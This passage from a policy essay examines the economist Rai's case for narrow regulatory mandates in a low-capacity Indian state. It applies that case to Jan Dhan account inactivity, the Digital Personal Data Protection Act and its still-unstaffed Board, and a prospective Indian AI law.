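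The government could not order banks to provide good service in the same way that it ordered them to open accounts. Rai wrote in a 2024 post that banks had little commercial reason to look after the account holders, because the accounts had free transactions and no minimum balance. He thinks the government mainly wanted a channel for paying welfare benefits directly, and it got one. In *Economic Development and Digital Transformation* (2024), the working paper behind that post, he adds that Aadhaar helped people open accounts mainly by serving as a physical identity card. If so, the surge in accounts was due more to government orders than to digital technology.

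Rai also objects to compulsion in digital payments. The government banned fees on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system, and required businesses with annual sales above 500 million rupees to accept it, although UPI was already growing well. Rai thinks Brazil's Pix system did better in less time without comparable measures. He wants the government to name the market failure that justifies each use of coercion, much as he and Shah had asked the RBI to justify its rule on card payments.

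Rai and Burman (2023) write in their year-end selection, *The Best of Ideas and Institutions, 2023*, that the rush to open accounts neglected the service that would have led people to use them. The World Bank also named the Jan Dhan scheme as a likely reason for inactive accounts, according to Rediff's *35% Bank Account Holders Had Inactive Accounts* (2025). But 33 per cent of account holders were already inactive in 2014, when the scheme was at most a few months old. Earlier official campaigns and poverty may each explain part of that. In *Exploring the Causes of Inactive Bank Accounts in India*, Kumar and Nag sorted people in the 2021 survey into three groups by the barriers they faced. Some had low incomes, poor access or few digital skills, while others saw no need for a bank. None of these studies compares similar people who opened accounts with and without official pressure, so the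 size of its effect is unknown.

### The figures since 2021

Account inactivity has fallen a good deal since the survey Rai used. Outlook Money's *Indian women still struggle to use financial services says World Bank report* gives the newer Findex figure as about 16 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in other low- and middle-income economies. The government's count covers only Jan Dhan accounts. Editorji's *Pradhan Mantri Jan Dhan Yojana* and The Wire reported this count for state-owned banks, while Rediff's *23% of PM Jan Dhan accounts inoperative* (2025) and Deccan Chronicle's *Every fourth PM Jan Dhan account inoperative* reported it for the whole scheme.

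| Year | Account holders inactive for a year (Findex) | Jan Dhan accounts unused for two years (official) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 33% | – |
| 2017 | 38% | 39.6% (state-owned banks, March) |
| 2021 | 35% | – |
| 2024 | 16% | 20.9% (state-owned banks, November) |
| 2025 | – | 23% (whole scheme, July); 26% (state-owned banks, September) |
| 2026 | – | 26% (whole scheme, August) |

The two measures can diverge because Findex counts people and the government counts accounts. Someone who has abandoned a Jan Dhan account but uses another one is active in the survey, while the abandoned account still adds to the official total.

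According to Findex figures cited in New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, over 89 per cent of adults have an account. With 16 per cent inactive, roughly three-quarters of adults have an account in use, compared with half in 2021. This weakens Rai's argument, since people may have found uses for accounts that officials had pushed on them. *Financial inclusion*, by the Delhi economic research institute NCAER, is also more favourable about the record than Rai is, and notes that deposits in Jan Dhan accounts doubled in four years. By August 2026 the average balance was about 5,300 rupees.

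The official figures have since reversed direction. In August 2026, about 154 million of the 590 million Jan Dhan accounts were inoperative, and 57 million held no money. State-owned banks received a target of 38 million new accounts for 2025–26, so the incentive Rai criticised remains.

### Could professional ethics do better?

In a review of *The Machinery of Government*, by the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath, Rai says that administrative law is not enough to govern officials' discretion and that professional ethics "probably matter more". The review appeared in *Reforming Criminal Defamation Law* (Rai and Burman, 2023). His point bears on all three cases because a tax officer often knows whether a demand will survive in court, and a banker knows that a one-rupee deposit is a sham, while a tribunal may find out years later or never.

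Heath considers whether civil servants should answer to ministers through the chain of command, to the public directly, or to the norms of their own profession. He favours professional norms because officials know so much more about their work than anyone who might supervise them. Civil servants would form their own idea of good policy from efficiency, equality and liberty, principles that he thinks liberal states already embody. Elected politicians would rank these principles when they conflict. Cost-benefit analysis is one of his examples. Rai and Shah wanted the law to impose it on regulators, whereas Heath argues that it grew out of ideals within the civil service. Some Indian regulators have ignored their own rules on such analysis, which suggests that the rules do little unless officials share those ideals.

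An officer with strong professional norms would refuse to issue a tax demand that she expected to be overturned. But Heath's ideal official has a secure job, and an officer whose next posting depends on this year's collections has much to lose by refusing. Norms also can't replace the corruption law. An honest official and a corrupt one will both say that a deal served the public, and somebody outside the service has to decide which to believe. So ethics could prevent many of the bad decisions that courts now correct late, provided the law protects officials who act ethically.

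Rai finds Heath unclear about when the state may override people's choices for their own good. He also thinks Heath's book assumes a stable liberal democracy. When a new government sharply reorders a country's priorities, civil servants may struggle to tell a legitimate change from an attack on one of the basic principles.

### Can a weak state afford to wait?

One objection to this view is that a state that holds back until it is capable may never achieve much. *Financial Inclusion as a Path to Equality* (2026), a paper for the prime minister's economic advisers, argues that the state had to act because private firms could never have built India's digital identity, basic accounts and shared payment system. The returns were low, and no firm could coordinate all the others. This is the kind of market failure Rai asks the government to show.

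The case for building the systems is stronger than the case for forcing people to use them. Rai praises much of what India built but objects to the compulsion added later. Kenya also raised account ownership from 42 to 79 per cent in the same decade, with only 2 per cent of accounts inactive. It started from a higher base than India, but its record suggests that wide coverage need not leave so many accounts idle. The need for a welfare channel does not justify the idle accounts either. Findex counts a benefit payment as a deposit, so an account that was inactive in 2021 had not delivered benefits that year.

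The objection is stronger on corruption. Sukhtankar and Vaishnav (2015), in *Corruption in India*, reviewed the research and concluded that India is held back by the government's limited will and ability to punish. This points towards more prosecution, whereas Rai fears the side effects of prosecution. Yet they also list weak enforcement capacity and complicated regulation among the deep causes of corruption, which is close to his diagnosis. They found that direct benefit transfers work better than most technological fixes because they bypass corrupt officials. Ideas for India's *What do we know about corruption in India* argues that going around weak institutions may be necessary for now but is unsustainable, and recommends that Parliament repeal outdated laws as well as pass new ones.

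The case for broad powers is weakest in tax. Tax demands that fail in court bring in little money and take up time that officers could spend pursuing real evasion. Other people may pay their taxes because they fear an audit, an effect that Rai does not estimate, but they may also decide not to invest for the same reason.

Acting fast is easier for the state to defend when it provides a service than when it punishes. An unused bank account costs the bank a little to maintain, and its owner may use it later, as many Indians seem to have done after 2021. But a firm that closes while its property is frozen gains little from winning its appeal, and an official acquitted after ten years has still spent those years facing the case.

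## Data protection and AI: applying the approach to digital technology

In December 2019 the Indian government introduced a Personal Data Protection Bill, which proposed a new regulator for organisations that handle personal data in every sector of the economy. Eight days later, Rai published *Parliament Must Rework the Data Protection Bill* (Rai, 2019) in the Hindustan Times. He argues that the success of such a law depends on what it covers and how well the state implements it.

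He had already discussed both at length in a Leap Blog essay, *A Pragmatic Approach to Data Protection* (Rai, 2018). The essay is about one proposed regulator, but it is the closest he has come to a general account of how to start a regulator.

### Starting with a narrow mandate

In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that Indians have a fundamental right to privacy. A government committee under Justice Srikrishna, who had earlier chaired the financial commission, was already working on a data protection law. Its white paper favoured a long list of rights and a powerful Data Protection Authority to enforce them, and many respondents wanted more rights and a stronger regulator. Rai thought this was a mistake, because a right in a statute does little for anyone if the regulator can't enforce it. His submission to the committee, *Comments on the White Paper of the Committee of Experts*, notes that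 a World Bank index of regulatory quality ranked India 123rd of 209 countries and territories in 2016, though he treats such indices as a rough guide.

Data protection is also unusually hard to regulate. Rai borrows a test from the development researchers Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who ask how much judgment a public task needs and how many decisions it involves. Monetary policy needs a lot of judgment, but a few capable people can supply it. Aadhaar enrolment involves a vast number of transactions, but staff can follow a routine. Data protection needs judgment in a vast number of cases. A wealth manager, for example, has good reasons to collect a lot of information about a client, so an official has to understand wealth management to judge whether the firm collects too much. The same agency must also make that judgment about hospitals and mobile games.

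A new regulator will therefore have low capacity for some years, whatever law Parliament passes. Parliament can decide only how much to require of it. Rai sets out the options in a matrix and recommends a path through it.

| | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
|---|---|---|
| High capacity | Second stage | Third stage |
| Low capacity | Where to start | Where a new regulator may get stuck |

Rai expects that if a regulator starts with a broad mandate, its staff will be too overloaded to learn any one task well. They will still need public support, so they may copy the procedures of respected agencies without achieving much, and may turn to bans and heavy penalties to look effective. A data regulator could do particular harm in this way because its inspectors would see so much personal data. Parliament would struggle to narrow the mandate later, since that would mean taking protections away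 from people.

Rai adds in his submission that Indian laws often avoid the problem by giving regulators the kind of vague objectives that Roy and colleagues criticise. The RBI can then choose its own priorities, and he thinks bank customers have arguably had weak protection as a result.

The narrow mandate he proposes centres on informed consent. For a reasonable fee, people could find out whether a firm held data about them, see it and correct it. The authority would hold firms to the terms their users had accepted. It would also set minimum standards of data security, which users can't check for themselves. The law would at first exempt small organisations and firms that process data only abroad, and existing regulators such as the RBI would supervise the firms they already inspect.

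Rai would have the authority concentrate on essential services such as health care, and let people who hand their data to a game face the consequences. He worries about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when someone else protects them. Bank regulators face it too, but they control which firms may call themselves banks, whereas nobody can control how much personal data people create and share.

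He also wanted a majority of the authority's board to be independent and the statute to specify how members are appointed and removed. He recommended safeguards for rule-making and adjudication much like those proposed for financial regulators.

The argument for starting small is persuasive, but this mandate is larger than it looks. The authority would have to decide whether consent was truly informed in every sector that has no supervisor of its own, and Rai says such decisions can take considerable judgment. He also notes that Facebook had no data centre in India when he wrote, so the exemption for foreign processing might have left one of the largest collectors of Indians' data outside the law. He responds that India could force unwilling foreign firms to register only by threatening something like a ban, which would cut Indians off from useful services.

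### From an authority to a board

The government's 2019 bill was much broader. According to Burman (2023), in *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*, it would have required firms to obtain consent, keep data accurate and secure, delete it after use and let people take it to a competitor. Firms classed as significant would also have had to register in India and carry out audits. The bill would have restricted the transfer of some data abroad and let the government demand non-personal data from companies.

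The Data Protection Authority would have written detailed regulations on these duties, drafted codes of conduct, collected information from firms, investigated them and fined them. Burman thinks it would arguably have been more powerful than the European agencies it resembled, because it could have written many more rules. In Rai's matrix, this was a broad mandate for an organisation that did not yet exist.

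Critics also objected that the bill exempted the government too freely, according to Context's *India's data protection bill goes back to the drawing board*. A parliamentary committee reported on the bill in December 2021. The government then withdrew the bill and published a very different draft in November 2022. Parliament passed a version of that draft in August 2023 as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act.

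The Act replaces the authority with a Data Protection Board, which inquires into data breaches and complaints and can fine a firm up to 2.5 billion rupees. The Board can't write regulations, and it can demand information from a firm only during an inquiry. Suppose a pharmacy app asks customers for their date of birth. Under the 2019 bill, the authority could have issued a regulation on what pharmacies may collect. The Act requires only that the company limit itself to the data it needs, and the company decides what that is until somebody complains and the Board disagrees.

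Burman (2022), in *Resisting the Leviathan*, welcomed this change when the draft appeared. He argues that European countries had almost three decades of privacy regulation and court decisions to draw on when they adopted their current law, while India had almost none. An Indian authority would have had to learn about every sector at once or impose the same standards on all of them. Small firms would have suffered most, since large technology companies already bear many of the costs. He prefers to let the Board develop standards case by case, and accepts that India may need a full regulator later.

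His claim that this gives firms more certainty is doubtful. The rules will change less often, but firms may learn what a rule means only when the Board punishes someone for breaking it. Standards also emerge slowly from cases, and only on points that somebody has complained about.

Burman's reasoning is close to Rai's, and Rai thanks him in the 2018 essay for useful discussions, but the defence of the Board is Burman's, and how far Rai would agree can only be inferred. The Board's small set of tasks suits Rai's advice to start narrow. However, Rai wanted the regulator to write rules. The Act leaves this to the government and also lets ministers exempt any firm from any part of it, so the state's power shrank much less than the regulator's mandate. Ministers can grant exemptions only in the first five years after the Act commences, but an exemption can last indefinitely, and Burman criticises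 the lack of any guidance on when to grant one.

### The Board's independence

Mukund (2024), in *Guardians or Gatekeepers?*, calls the Board an extension of the government, which appoints its members, writes the rules and can exempt its own agencies from the Act. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, also warns against assuming that a regulator is independent just because a law created it.

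Government appointments alone do not show that the Data Protection Board lacks independence, since Roy and colleagues would also have let the ministry appoint every member of a financial regulator's board. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act bars the government from worsening a Board member's terms during their tenure, and firms can appeal the Board's orders to the existing telecom tribunal.

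The criticism is more serious here because the government holds so much personal data. If a citizen complains about a welfare database, the government has chosen the people who hear the complaint and written the rules they apply. Rai thought data protection mattered more in public bodies than in private ones in one respect, because people often give the state their data under an implied threat of coercion. He doubted that fines would work on public bodies, since taxpayers ultimately pay them, and suggested that the authority advise and audit those bodies instead. The Board deals mainly with breaches and complaints and has no such role.

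Some people who liked the narrower approach shared the worry. *Global Technology Summit 2022 Action Points* (Sharma, Rai and colleagues 2023) summarises a closed discussion of the 2022 draft at a conference that Carnegie India organised with the foreign ministry. Participants disagreed about whether India needed a full authority, but most thought the draft did too little to make the Board independent. The paper has seven authors and reports a discussion, so it does not show what Rai himself thought.

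### A regulator without members

More than three years after Parliament passed the Act, the Board had no chairperson or members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, with a 30-day deadline. It had still not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to an official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

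Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, noted in August that courts were already referring litigants to the Board. A rule that took effect on 13 November lets companies apply to the Board to become consent managers, intermediaries through which people control who may use their data. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asks whether the Board is ready for consent managers. The ministry opened an online portal for the applications, and IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that the Board would assess them. The main duties on firms take effect on 13 May 2027, according to Bhumi Sharma in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*.

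This delay exposes a gap in the argument for narrow mandates, because a regulator with few tasks has a better chance of learning to do them only once it has staff. The Board could also face its first complaints, breaches and registrations all at once, the kind of early overload Rai wanted to avoid. The delay is weak evidence about whether the narrow design is sound, since a larger authority would have needed the same ministry to appoint its members.

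### Rai on automated decisions

Rai does not appear to have published anything on how to regulate AI or on its risks. Sharma and colleagues mention AI only in passing, in sections on subjects such as health records and biotechnology. Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu wrote Carnegie India's 2024 paper on whether India needs new AI regulations.

Rai comes closest to discussing AI in the 2018 essay, where he opposes a general right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing. The committee's white paper had described people who lost jobs, driving licences or voting rights because a computer system confused them with someone else. Rai replies that these were mistakes, and that the organisations had no incentive to penalise the people concerned. He argues that automated processing has benefits as well as drawbacks, and that a right would oblige the regulator to act in every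 individual case, however small. He would have the regulator aim to reduce serious harm overall, with power to intervene above a certain threshold.

The threshold is sensible for a regulator with few staff, but the point about incentives is weak. An organisation that doesn't want to harm anyone may still spend too little on preventing errors if other people suffer the consequences. Rai's own essay lists the harm that a firm's mistakes cause users among the market failures that justify regulation. A voter whom a computer has wrongly removed from the electoral roll also needs a remedy of her own, which a lower overall error rate does not provide.

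### India's turn towards an AI law

Until 2026, the Indian government planned to regulate AI without a separate law. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing statutes, including the data protection Act, and on regulators such as the RBI and SEBI to deal with AI in their sectors. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan (2026) approves of this approach in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, traces it to an RBI committee report from August 2025, and argues that developing countries should not copy foreign rules before they understand the harm or can enforce the rules. The guidelines favour technical standards, a database of AI incidents, and "sandboxes", in which a regulator watches a limited trial before writing rules. Rai had proposed a sandbox for data protection in 2018.

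In February 2026 the ministry amended its internet rules to deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. Platforms must label synthetic content and use automated tools to detect it. They must remove a deepfake within three hours of a government or court order, down from thirty-six. A platform that breaks these rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Rajagopalan expects platforms to remove lawful material to be safe. She also points out that the rules took effect before the incident database, testing benchmarks and labelling standards were ready.

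The Indian government's view on regulating AI changed during 2026. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had earlier said that technology should evolve first and regulation could follow, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported that on 9 July the ministry's most senior civil servant said it would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. By 23 October he was saying that AI's risks warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

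The consultation paper missed its deadline. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 6 December 2026).

### What an Indian AI law might cover first

Rai's tests for a data regulator can also be applied to an AI law, although he has not endorsed the answers below.

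Rai would presumably first ask which serious problem the law should solve and which market failure causes it. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) lists the minister's subjects for the paper as safety, deepfakes, skills and making sure nobody is left behind. Deepfakes clearly meet this test because they harm people who had no part in making them. Training workers requires teachers and money, but hardly needs a regulator. "Safety" is too vague to be a mandate. It could cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a model that helps a criminal break into a bank's computers, and these call for different expertise.

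Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, want a comprehensive law that focuses on protecting workers and making India more resilient to geopolitical shocks. These may be good aims, but one new regulator would struggle to pursue them in addition to all of the minister's aims.

Pritchett and Woolcock's test helps choose among the tasks. Checking whether a platform has labelled synthetic videos involves many cases but fairly little judgment, if the detection tools work. Testing the most powerful models for dangerous abilities needs much judgment but involves few models, so a small expert team could do it, much as a small committee can set interest rates. Deciding whether each automated refusal of a job or a loan was fair needs judgment in millions of cases. A new body could start with either of the first two tasks and leave lending to the RBI.

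Other parts of Rai's advice apply poorly to AI. He wanted users to bear more responsibility for what they share, but the victim of a deepfake may have shared nothing unusual. He would also have left firms that process data abroad outside the law at first. Rajagopalan writes that the Indian developer Sarvam does very well at reading documents and recognising Indian languages, but that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini comfortably outperform it at general reasoning and coding. An AI law with Rai's territorial limit could therefore fail to cover the models that most need testing.

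### Fast-changing technology and flexible powers

A narrow mandate also has a drawback when technology changes quickly, because the problem may change after Parliament has defined it. Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a comprehensive AI law would soon be out of date. He concluded that India should wait, but the same premise can support a short law that gives officials broad powers to write rules as they learn. Rajagopalan notes that the deepfake rules are easier to amend than a statute would be. The ministry's reason for delaying its consultation paper also supports the case for a short law, since models that change fast enough to make a discussion document outdated can do the same to an Act.

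India's record on data protection strengthens the objection. Rai's plan depends on Parliament widening the regulator's mandate once it has proved itself. The government appointed the Srikrishna committee in July 2017, and the main duties on firms will take effect nearly ten years later. If a second law takes as long, the regulator's mandate may stay narrow through several generations of AI.

Broad powers would not have filled an empty Board, however, and officials who can change rules quickly can also make bad ones. A better compromise is to define the harm narrowly and give the regulator flexible powers to deal with it. For example, an Act could require a regulator to prevent AI systems from helping people attack essential computer networks, and let it decide which tests to require as the systems change. The data authority Rai proposed in 2018 could skip consultation and impact analysis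 in an emergency, but the resulting regulation would lapse after six months.

Even this compromise leaves some dangers outside the mandate until Parliament acts. Rai could accept that in data protection because many of the protections he postponed dealt with nuisances such as unwanted marketing calls. It is harder to accept for AI if the danger left out is serious, so the case for starting narrow depends on choosing the first task well.
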